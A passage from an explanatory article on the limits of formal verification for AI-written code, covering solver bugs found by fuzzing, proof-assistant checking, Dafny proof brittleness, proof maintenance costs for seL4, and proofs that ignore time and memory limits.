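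These counts do not show how often a verifier's proofs are wrong. Once4All generated about ten million formulas, and 727 of them triggered a bug. The formulas were adversarial tests for solvers, so the rate does not measure errors in ordinary proofs, just as a successful hack does not measure how often a program fails on ordinary inputs. Wrong verdicts still matter for AI-written code, because a generator that makes many attempts against the same solver is more likely to come across one.

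### What a full proof leaves open

A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq can reduce the dependence on a solver. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that a language model can write the proof and a separate checker can then confirm it, so nobody has to trust the model. The checker may also have bugs.

With verifiers that rely on solvers, such as Dafny, a failed proof may have little to do with the program. Donaldson describes how renaming a variable or reordering some statements can make a working proof fail or time out. Amazon Web Services, a heavy user of Dafny, has reported the same problem after small, seemingly unrelated edits in its own projects. Two generators could write equally good programs and get different pass rates because one writes in a style that suits the solver. Rerunning the verifier after harmless edits would show how much of a difference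 in pass rates comes from this instability.

A proof also applies to only one version of the program. When the developers of seL4 added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year, according to Donaldson. Language models may greatly reduce this work, but each new version still needs its own check.

Finally, a proof normally doesn't cover time or memory limits, which is why only 30% of the verified contest programs by Breen and colleagues passed the contest's tests.
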